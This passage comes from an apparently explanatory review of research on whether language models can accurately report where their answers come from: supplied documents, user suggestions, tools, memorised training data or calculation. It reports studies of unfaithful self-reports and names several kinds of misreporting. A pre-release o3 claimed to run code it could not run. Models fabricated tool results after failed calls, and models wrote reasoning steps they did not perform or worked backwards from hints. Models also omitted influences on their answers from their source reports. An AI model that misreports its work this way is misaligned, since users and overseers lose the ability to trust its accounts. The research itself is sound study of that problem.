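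When Qwen3-8B received the question's cache from a run with an irrelevant document, it wrongly answered in 77.4% of cases that its own document didn't mention the subject. This side effect points towards availability, because the transplanted cache seems to have carried information about whether the document was relevant.

Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate a model's use of a document from the document's availability. They kept the false document and changed the instructions to favor the model's memory. Answers and reports were as expected under both instructions for 48.4% of facts in the smaller OLMo model and 77.9% in the smaller Qwen model. Reports can therefore change with the source that supplied the answer even when the document stays the same. But the answers changed too, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", which gives the model another clue to the source. The researchers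 conclude that they have not isolated a signal of use.

### How accurate are source reports?

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or saying "none". The researchers compared these reports with what happened when they removed the information. In most tests, the information was a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure".

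The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as *influential* if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four new attempts. They counted it as non-influential if the model had given a different answer, or gave the suggested one at least three times without any prompting. The score was:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited) ÷ 2

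A model that always credits the user scores 0.50, and so does one that never does. Eleven commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
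| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Suppose that users' suggestions determine 10% of a model's answers. If GPT-5.5 credits the user for an answer, the chance that the suggestion determined it rises from 10% to about 21%. If Claude Opus 5.5 credits the user, the chance rises to roughly a third. But if Opus reports "none", the chance only falls to about 9%, so that report is almost no evidence that the suggestion had no effect.

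The reports also depended on the kind of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential user suggestions. When the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, contained an answer key, the model's reports had a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When it contained a neutral note instead, the model credited the note in 100% of influential cases and 96% of non-influential ones. These reports seem to reflect habits about which sources to mention more than what affected the answer.

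The test has two limitations. The commercial models rarely changed their answers to fit a suggestion, so each one's result is based on only 126 to 396 cases in which a suggestion did change the answer. A model might also take "depends on" to include information that supported an answer it would have given anyway. That could explain why some models credited information that hadn't changed their answers, but not why most models left out suggestions that had.

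Zhou and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-8B on passages that argued for a wrong answer, and its balanced accuracy was 0.66. It tended to credit a passage even when the passage had made no difference. They did not test the commercial models on retrieved passages.

### Invented tool use

A model's reports about its tool use are easier to check, because a log can show whether the tool ran. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop it did not have.

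Some false reports of tool use arise partly from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs of 13 older models that ended in wrong answers. The share with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small Llama-based model. Commercial models made no successful tool call in 469 of the wrong runs. In 462 of those, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in a single response. The software accepted the final answer and stopped before the tool could run, so the answer contained the result the model predicted.

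Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with the model's own built-in tool-calling method, so the rate depends on the interface as well as the model.

A model may also invent an answer when a tool does run but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account. The model had to call a tool, which always failed. The researchers classed 14.1% of the 688 answers as dishonest. In all but one of these, the model gave an invented or unusable value as if it were real, and in the other it blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

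The result depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error message, but 45.3% were when it reported success and put "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. After a model calls an account service and gets a reply marked "ok", the text that follows normally gives a balance.

Sethi and colleagues removed most of the problem by telling the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering. The share of dishonest answers fell to 0.87%, and the status was accurate in at least 99.7% of cases. The model could evidently detect a failed retrieval but often didn't report it unless the format required it to. The status describes what the tool returned, which the model can check by reading its context, but it doesn't show what caused the answer.

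### Explaining a calculation

A report can be right about the kind of origin an answer had and still be wrong about the process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum, while another works out from the 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the usual school method of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

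Claude assembled the answer and correctly reported that it had calculated the sum, but the steps it described were not the ones the researchers found. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal way of doing it.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote steps that matched its internal processing, which included finding the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but researchers found no sign of one. If the prompt hinted at the result, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that result.

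These are single cases in one model, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. A calculation could have happened in the part the method missed. The backwards reasoning is stronger evidence, because the researchers could see the hint affecting the steps that supposedly led to the answer.

Larger tests also find that models don't always report what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. In Chen and colleagues (2025), models' written reasoning left out cues that had influenced their answers. In Young (2026), reasoning models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

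Zhou and colleagues found the same gap after training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge a user's influence in its reasoning. Those acknowledgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the source line in the final answer scored 0.50, no better than chance, so the training would not have helped a reader who saw only the final answer.

### Why a trace doesn't guarantee an accurate report

A model can have the trace and still give false reports if the trace is only one influence on what it writes. Another influence is what the model has learned from human text about how a plausible reply to the question usually looks. Afendulev and colleagues gave their models a simple situation and a choice of two words, so this second influence may have been weak. A question about arithmetic makes a familiar explanation likely, and a request to list sources may make the reply "none" likely.

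Research on *introspection*, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, offers some support for this account. In a typical experiment, researchers add the pattern of numbers that represents a concept to the model's internal states, then ask whether it notices anything unusual. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The models reported noticing something before they named the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. But according to the paper, they may have invented the rest of what they wrote about the experience.

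An internal signal can also exist without reaching the text. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had added a concept, but its hidden states contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate in the model's replies rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

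*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies a possible reason for such denials. Some features in the late layers promote "No" as the default reply, and the model can answer "Yes" only if signs of an added concept suppress those features. Disabling the parts of the model that promote refusals greatly improved detection.

Detecting an artificially added concept is a different task from identifying the source of an answer. But the experiments do show that a model's hidden states can contain the information needed for an accurate report even when the model writes the opposite. Afendulev and colleagues cite an experiment closer to source reporting, in which Jack Lindsey inserted words into Claude's reply that Claude had not chosen. Adding a concept to the hidden states beforehand made Claude more likely to accept the inserted words as intentional. As with the transplanted cache,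 changing the internal state changed the model's account of text that had already been written.

### The human parallel

People also have to work out where their memories came from, which psychologists call *source monitoring*. Deciding whether one perceived or imagined something is called *reality monitoring*. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) explains that memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more signs of the mental effort of imagining them. These clues are useful but can mislead. Psychologists link failures of reality monitoring to *confabulation*, in which a person sincerely gives a false account.

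Ranjan and colleagues gave a similar task to six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. For some word pairs, the user supplied both words. For others, the model made up the second word. When the researchers asked immediately who had supplied a word, the models recognised all of their own. When the question came after a whole series of pairs, they did much worse:

| Condition | Model's own words identified | User's words identified | Average |
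|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed, without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Delayed, with feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Guessing would give an average of 50%. Without feedback, the models tended to attribute their own words to the user, and people show a similar bias with word pairs. Feedback removed this tendency but didn't make the models better, on average, at telling the two sources apart. But the six models differed a lot, and newer ones may do better.

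The parallel is limited because a person who confabulates has usually lost access to what happened, whereas a model's earlier words can still be in its context. But in both cases the report can be an inference from clues, and a sincere tone is no evidence that the inference is correct.

### Training better reports

If models often leave useful information out of their reports, training might bring it out. Zhou and colleagues developed a method called CREDIT that uses the results of their removal test as training labels:

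1. The model answers a question with a suggestion or other supplied information, and adds a line naming its sources.
2. The researchers remove the information and ask the question four more times.
3. They rewrite only the source line, so that it credits the information if removing it changed the answer and says "none" if it made no difference.
4. They train the model on the corrected examples.

On the 1,708 questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.79, well above the best commercial model. When the answer agreed with the user's suggestion, accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Readers most need the model's report in these cases, because the text shows the agreement but not whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

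The training didn't produce a general ability to identify sources. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy for tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nobody. Training on four kinds of information worked better and carried over to some new kinds, but it barely improved the model's reports about notes in the system prompt.

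Better reports also don't prove that the model learned to read a trace. It could instead have learned to estimate whether it would have known the answer, which is closer to the judging explanation. When the untrained model was asked whether it knew the answer, its replies were less accurate than the trained model's reports, so the reports reflect more than that simple self-assessment. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model introspects.

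Across several kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong about where its answer came from in about one in six cases. The researchers examined 50 false credits and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false credits, the model named information it hadn't needed. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer as its own knowledge when the answer depended on the supplied information. Both errors were more common when the model was unsure of the answer.

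## Can a worked-out answer be told from a remembered one?

If the context doesn't contain the answer, the model must have recalled it or assembled it. Arithmetic looks like the easiest place to tell which, because the model can write down the steps of a calculation. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word problem about a hunter called Rick. One night, Rick kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars. The next day, he kills three fewer cougars than the night before, and three times as many wolves as cougars. How many animals does he kill altogether?

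The answer is 73, because there were 25 animals on the first night, then 12 cougars and 36 wolves. The model in the example wrote five tidy steps but got 46, because it calculated the number of wolves on the second day as 3 × 3 instead of 3 × 12.

### Recited steps and silent calculation

Even correct steps do not show that a model calculated anything. If the problem and its solution were in the training data, the model could reproduce the solution from memory, much as a student can recite a proof without understanding it. Written reasoning also may not match the model's internal process, as the previous section explained.

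A bare "73" is just as ambiguous, because a model can do some calculation in its layers before it writes the first token. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long reasoning. The researchers gave the models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, cut off the written reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately.

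With all the reasoning removed, the largest model still solved about 20% of the problems on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. Accuracy rose as the researchers restored more of the text. Most of the early gains came on problems where the correct answer had not yet appeared in the visible reasoning, so the model could not have copied it from there, though it could still have used intermediate results, such as the 12 cougars.

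Models have a limited ability to give the correct answer before it appears in their reasoning. Liu and colleagues scored this ability from 0 to 1. In English, the smallest model scored 0.38 on the school problems but 0.03 on competition problems. In Swahili, it scored only 0.08 on the school problems.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why long problems are harder to solve without writing out steps. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. A correct answer without steps is therefore better evidence of recall when the problem is a very long calculation than when it is Rick's hunting trip. But some chatbots hide their reasoning, so a reader who sees no steps can't assume that the model wrote none.

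### Changing the problem

Researchers can separate recall from calculation better with a *perturbation test*, in which they change the problem slightly and ask again. One version changes a number and therefore the right answer. If Rick kills 16 cougars on the first night instead of 15, the total becomes 26 + 13 + 39 = 78. The other rewords the problem but keeps its meaning, so the answer is still 73.

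| Version of the problem | Correct calculation | Recall of the original answer | Calculation with the 3 × 3 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 73 | 46 |
| 16 cougars instead of 15 | 78 | 73 | 48 |
| Reworded | 73 | 73, if the model still recognises the problem | 46 |

Correct calculation and recall both give 73 on the original problem, but changing the number can show which one the model is using. If the model calculates, its answer should change too, rather than stay at 73 as it should with recall. Rewording the problem should make little difference to calculation but may disrupt recall that depends on the exact text.

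Liu and colleagues applied both tests to the problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. The results for the largest model were:

| Test | Language | No written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number: original answer returned | English | 32% | 20% |
| | Japanese | 47% | 26% |
| | Swahili | 37% | 22% |
| Reworded: correct answer | English | 81% | 99% |
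| | Japanese | 85% | 98% |
| | Swahili | 83% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but mostly recalculated. The first figures probably overstate recall. About 10% of the changed problems kept their original answer, so returning it was correct. The models also had ten attempts at each problem, and one match with the original answer was enough, so a model that guessed widely had more chances to hit it.

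The rest of the evidence for calculation is also weaker than it looks. The number test counted how often the old answer came back, not how often the new answer was right, so some of the other 68% in English may have been mistakes. The rewording test started from problems that each model had already solved at least once in ten attempts, so some of the fall to 81% might have happened even if the researchers had repeated the original wording.

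### Why a failure does not prove recall

Suppose a model answers the changed problem with 48. This is wrong, but it is the result of making the 3 × 3 mistake with the new number, so the model probably miscalculated rather than recalling the stored answer. A test that records only right and wrong would treat 48 and 73 alike, although they probably have different origins.

Changing a problem can also make it harder. Li and colleagues replaced the numbers in school problems with larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers (such as 1010 wolves and 1111 cougars). The accuracy of OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. It also fell on formulas without any story, from 89.8% to 39.3%.

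Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model relies heavily on memorised patterns. That may be partly right, but a person who understood the problem perfectly would also make more mistakes in binary. Changing 15 to 16 doesn't make the numbers harder to work with, so a failure after that change is stronger evidence of memorisation.

### Scoring each token for memorisation

A written solution can mix recalled and calculated parts, so a single verdict on the whole solution may be too crude. Li and colleagues' method, STIM, scores each token separately. It takes the 20 most probable candidates for the next token and counts how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data:

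local score = rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and their frequencies after those words

A score of 1 means the model ranks the candidates in the same order as their frequencies, and a score near 0 means its ranking doesn't follow frequency. Two other scores use words from the question and from earlier in the answer.

In one example, a model asked to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, and the score for the words in the question was 0.03. The model seems to have followed a familiar phrase instead of counting.

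Li and colleagues examined wrong tokens in the first faulty step of each solution. The local score was the highest of the three scores for 67% of these tokens in ordinary word problems and 47% in the harder versions. The 67% doesn't mean that memorised phrases caused two-thirds of the mistakes, because one of the three scores always has to be the highest, and a common continuation can also be the one that a calculation would produce.

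The scores contain some information about errors. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was a wrong token in 31% of cases, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. High scores were more typical of correct steps on ordinary problems, but more typical of wrong steps on unfamiliar ones. Memorised equations help when they fit the problem. The method also requires a model whose training data researchers can search.

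### Steps written towards a known answer

*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models' success depends on seeing the answer. It used 158 puzzles that other researchers had altered so that a familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle is how many corners a square has after someone removes a side. The expected answer is four, but models often answered five, which is probably the answer to the better-known puzzle about cutting off a corner.

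Five models attempted the puzzles with different amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| None | 28.6% |

Five more models were tested on only the first and last versions. Across all ten, average accuracy was 84.8% with the answer and 28.2% without help. When the prompt gave the answer, only about 20% of the responses mentioned this. To a reader, the rest would have looked like independent solutions, even though the model already had the answer.

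Wu and colleagues conclude that models' memory is anchored mainly to answers rather than patterns of reasoning. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the answers were in the prompt, so a model that used one had retrieved it rather than recalled it from training. The reasoning also doubled accuracy when the answer was masked, compared with no help, although some remaining sentences hinted at the answer. The low scores without help are better evidence of recall, because they suggest that models often answer a puzzle with the stored solution to a similar one.

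### Recall that depends on calculation

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that a model can calculate the right answer internally and still write a memorised one. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training data gave 7143 instead of 5485. The wrong answers were random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them.

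Early in training, the models learned to add and gave the correct sum even for problems whose answers in the training data were wrong, although they had never seen those correct sums. Later they memorised the wrong answers but still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then translated the hidden states into digits at each of the four layers. For the memorised additions, the third layer gave the correct first digit in about 50% of cases and the memorised one in about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the model was still working out the sum and then replacing it with the memorised answer.

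A second experiment suggests that models used the intermediate results when recalling memorised answers. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and again had some wrong answers to memorise. Removing the information about the mentor from the hidden states made the memorised answers less likely as well, although a model that had memorised the answer to the whole question would not need to know who Adam's mentor was.

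These were tiny models on artificial tasks, and a large model may store a popular puzzle differently. But the results show that a model can both recall and calculate an answer to the same question. This makes perturbation tests harder to interpret, since a small change could stop the last-layer replacement and reveal a correct calculation the model was already doing.

Nwadike and colleagues' account also makes the boundary between remembered and worked-out answers less clear. They distinguish *memorisation*, which reproduces text almost exactly, from *comprehension*, which uses learned associations and still works after rewording. *Reasoning*, in their account, is a search through intermediate steps, with a choice at each one about how to continue. A model that has seen three school problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may be able to complete the next one by following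 a familiar pattern.

Rick's problem shows how such a model could pass both perturbation tests. It could recall the method (find the cougars, multiply by three, add everything) and apply it to the new number to get 78. It would then have assembled the total using a recalled method. It might also have recalled that 3 × 13 is 39, as people recall multiplication tables. It is therefore clearer to ask which parts of an answer the model recalled than to put the whole answer in one category.

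The type of question doesn't show whether an answer was worked out or remembered because, as Nabi (2026) points out in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a factual question may still be answered by reasoning. Nabi found that the hidden states of a small Qwen model separated mathematics problems from factual questions perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a classifier that saw only the questions' vocabulary did almost as well (0.99).

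### Answers that did not exist during training

A model can't recall a complete answer that nobody knew when its training ended. Forecasts are the clearest case. A model can't have memorised the result of next month's election, so a long record of accurate forecasts is good evidence that it can forecast.

Even such a record doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to each forecast. A system with web access could copy a published forecast, and a system without it could still recall how often similar events had happened before.

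*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that if a model saw the outcome of a past event in training, its "forecast" of that outcome can't reveal whether it can forecast. The model could give the same answer by working it out or by remembering it.

Researchers asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in particular quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. About half of all quarters passed this threshold, so guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters in its training data, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. That figure is rough because it covers only a handful of quarters, but the drop is hard to explain unless GPT-4o had remembered the earlier answers.

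A lower score on past data would not have solved the problem, because the model might have forgotten the later figures or might have been imitating a forecaster who didn't know them. Hiding names and dates is unreliable too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company, places, dates and numbers from a transcript of managers discussing results with investors, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

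New mathematical results provide another test, but someone has to check that they are new. Anthropic describes a number theory result from 2026, for which Claude's agents downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Such a search makes recall less likely but can't rule out an obscure paper outside the 54.

Even a new proof can include recalled or retrieved parts. Most proofs use established theorems, and a person may suggest the approach. According to Anthropic, the person working with Claude on the number theory result mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going", so the main ideas probably didn't come from the prompts. Claude could still have combined methods it remembered from training.

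### The disputed enzyme system

A result can also be new to the public but already known to some people. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude agents had found an unusual system in DNA data. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but its function is unknown. According to Anthropic, Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

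About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hunt's CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) adds that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had done and shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the company had understated how much people guided the search.

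In a New York Times story, republished by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If both statements are correct, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biologists.

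At least three explanations would produce the same description of the enzyme system:

- **Independent discovery:** the agents found a real pattern in DNA data that the Copenhagen team had also found.
- **Human guidance:** Anthropic's scientists directed the agents towards this kind of system, whether or not they knew of the Copenhagen work.
- **Leakage:** information from the team's conversations reached the model or the people running it, which Anthropic's account rules out.

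The similarity between the findings is weak evidence for leakage, because both teams were describing something that exists in nature. Two astronomers can report the same comet without copying each other. A shared mistake or an arbitrary name that both teams chose would be stronger evidence. Without such a clue, the agents' instructions and the record of their search would be a better guide to the finding's origin than the finding itself.

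### Guesses that become memories

The same answer can also have different origins at different times. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that a model can invent a false claim during training and later recall it.

The cause is the way developers train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is correct. The reward makes the whole text more likely, including any false claims in the reasoning. In Atmakuru and Goyal's illustration, a model correctly names Mount Everest, but its reasoning first places the mountain in Arizona. Training reinforces the claim about Arizona too, even if the model corrects it in the next sentence.

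Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on questions about stories and general knowledge, and collected false claims from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and tested the model at several stages of training:

memorisation score = average recall after the claim appeared − recall just before

Recall of these claims rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For comparison, the researchers collected unrewarded false claims that the models made on questions outside the training set. Recall of those rose by only 0.17 points, so general changes during training can't explain the difference.

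On the general knowledge questions, models memorised claims about as strongly whether or not they had retracted them, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. Rewarding a claim also made the models less likely to abstain when later asked about it, by 7.23 points on average.

An increase of about five points is modest, and choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted in conversation. But the claims also became more probable as free text, and false claims appeared in 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning, depending on the model and the questions.

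Searching the original training documents for such a claim could therefore be misleading. If the search found no page placing Everest in Arizona, the model would seem to have made the claim up on the spot, but it could be recalling a guess it made, and perhaps retracted, months earlier.

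## What do a model's internal states show about origin?

You can't tell from the text of a false claim whether the model just made it up or recalled an old guess. Anyone who runs the model can record its hidden states as it writes, and these may differ even when the words are the same. The attribution blind spot study found its strongest signal in the hidden states, but the dates of its passages may explain that result. A better test needs answers whose origin the researchers know in advance.

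### Building a probe for knowledge source

Researchers have often obtained such answers by creating a conflict between the context and the model's memory. As Brink and colleagues explain, Tighidet and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement that contradicted what they had learned. If a model repeated the statement, its answer came from the context, and if it gave the answer it had learned, it was drawing on memory. But a probe trained on such cases might learn how a model handles contradictions, which would be little help when the context and the model's memory agree.

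Brink and colleagues instead built a set of examples called AttriWiki, in which only one source should be able to supply the answer. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4o mini to select names from them and edit the text:

1. Three differently worded prompts test whether the model can produce a name it hasn't just read, such as that of the English king at the Battle of Evesham (Henry III). The name counts as known if any of the prompts succeeds.
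2. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini deletes it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
3. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage for the model to read. GPT-4o mini deletes a different name, so that a deletion doesn't give away the group.
4. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence of the form "The [description] is called". The researchers record the hidden states while the model completes it.

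This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The main probe combines the hidden states from all layers:

blended state = sum over all layers of (layer weight × hidden state at that layer)

probability of recall = σ(**w** · blended state + *b*)

The layer weights are positive and add up to 1. The second line is an ordinary linear probe, in which **w** holds the learned factors, *b* is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. Training sets **w**, *b* and the layer weights together. Nearly all of the total layer weight went to layers 10 to 24, out of 28 or 32.

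Brink and colleagues measured the results with *macro-F1*, the average of the probe's F1 scores for the two origins. An origin's F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that origin that are correct with the share of that origin's cases it identifies. A perfect score is 1.0. No Wikipedia article appeared in both the training and the test examples.

| What the classifier uses | Macro-F1 across the three models |
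|---|---|
| The text of the passage only | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Last layer, at the first word of the answer | 0.84 |
| All layers, at the first word of the answer | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| All layers, at the end of the name | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the scores by at most about 0.01. Without retraining, the linear probe was between 92% and more than 99% accurate on two other sets of questions: SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer, and WebQuestions, which has no passages. These two tests are easier than they look, because a probe could score perfectly just by detecting whether there was a passage.

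### Could the probe be taking a shortcut?

The classifiers that used only the passage show that its wording reveals little about the answer's origin, but they didn't have the answer. In AttriWiki, the passage contains the answer, a name, in every reading example and in none of the recall examples. A program that searched the passage for the answer would separate the two groups almost perfectly without access to the model. The probe could be doing something similar if the hidden states encode whether a name has already occurred.

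Brink and colleagues tested for such shortcuts in three ways. First, they added unrelated passages to questions the model could answer from memory. The probe classified 92% of these answers as coming from memory, so it doesn't just detect whether a passage is present.

They then tested only the Llama model with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer. The probe's accuracy was 72%, and the small neural network's was 54%, close to guessing. Repetition of the name evidently causes some of both classifiers' errors. But the model may also have copied some of the names from the unrelated passages, as the RAG model Atlas took "Milan" from a sentence that didn't mention a capital. In those cases, a "context" classification from the probe would be correct and the label would be wrong.

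In the last test, the model had stored the answer and the passage also contained it. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues point out that a probe that only detected whether the model had stored the fact would have attributed them to memory. But nobody knows the true origin of these answers, so we can't tell how many of the attributions were right. The probe would give this result if models usually take their answers from the documents they are given, but also if it detects that the passage contains the answer.

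The probe did less well on the conflicts that Tighidet and colleagues used, with a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, but still better than their own probe, which scored 0.64 to 0.76. Results also varied by subject: for Mistral, the score was 0.84 on geography but only 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, which are almost absent from AttriWiki.

### Does using the wrong source cause errors?

Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's classifications with the models' mistakes on SQuAD. When a model could answer from memory but was given an irrelevant passage, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those it attributed to memory. When a model couldn't answer from memory but was given the right passage, answers attributed to memory were only about 30% more likely to be wrong than those attributed to the passage.

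The second increase is surprisingly small, since an answer from memory should nearly always be wrong if the model hasn't learned the fact. If the error rate for answers attributed to memory was close to 100%, and that was only 30% higher than the rate for answers attributed to the passage, then about 77% of the latter must have been wrong. Strict marking may have inflated that rate, because the program could reject "smaller" when the expected answer was "smaller houses". But it seems more likely that many of the answers the probe attributed to memory had come from the passage.

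### Recall, misleading links and guesses

A probe that distinguishes only context from memory can't identify a guess. Cheang and colleagues studied the difference between guessing and recall, using 12,293 factual prompts without documents. They sorted each model's wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the prompt:

1. The model calculates its probabilities for the next token after a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".
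2. The researchers block attention from the last token to the subject ("Barack Obama") and calculate the probabilities again.
3. They measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero for identical sets and grows as they move apart.
4. If the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, they call the wrong answer an *associated hallucination*. Otherwise, it is an *unassociated hallucination*.

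Of the examples in the first section, "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is an associated hallucination and "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's is an unassociated one. Unassociated hallucinations are essentially guesses, and they were much more common than associated ones. The Llama model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Some of the correct answers may not be recalled. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must depend on the subject less than an associated hallucination does. Cheang and colleagues count these as recalled facts, but a few could be lucky guesses, such as naming English as the language of an American the model doesn't know.

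They then tested how well five signals separate correct answers from each kind of error:

| Signal (AUROC) | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
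| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. This limits their use for detecting errors but is promising for research on origin, which needs a signal that separates recall from guessing.

Part of the similarity between correct answers and associated hallucinations comes from the sorting method, which selects errors that depend strongly on the subject, but other measurements independently support the similarity. Disturbing the hidden states of the subject or the last token had similar effects on both groups. At layer 25 of the Llama model, the last token's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. Hidden states differ from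 one subject to the next when a model uses stored information about the subject, but stay closer to a common pattern set by the prompt's wording when it guesses.

The similarity also limits how well a model can be trained to refuse questions it would answer with a hallucination. Cheang and colleagues trained the Llama model to refuse questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of questions it could answer. Training on questions that had led to associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

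### Recognising a name

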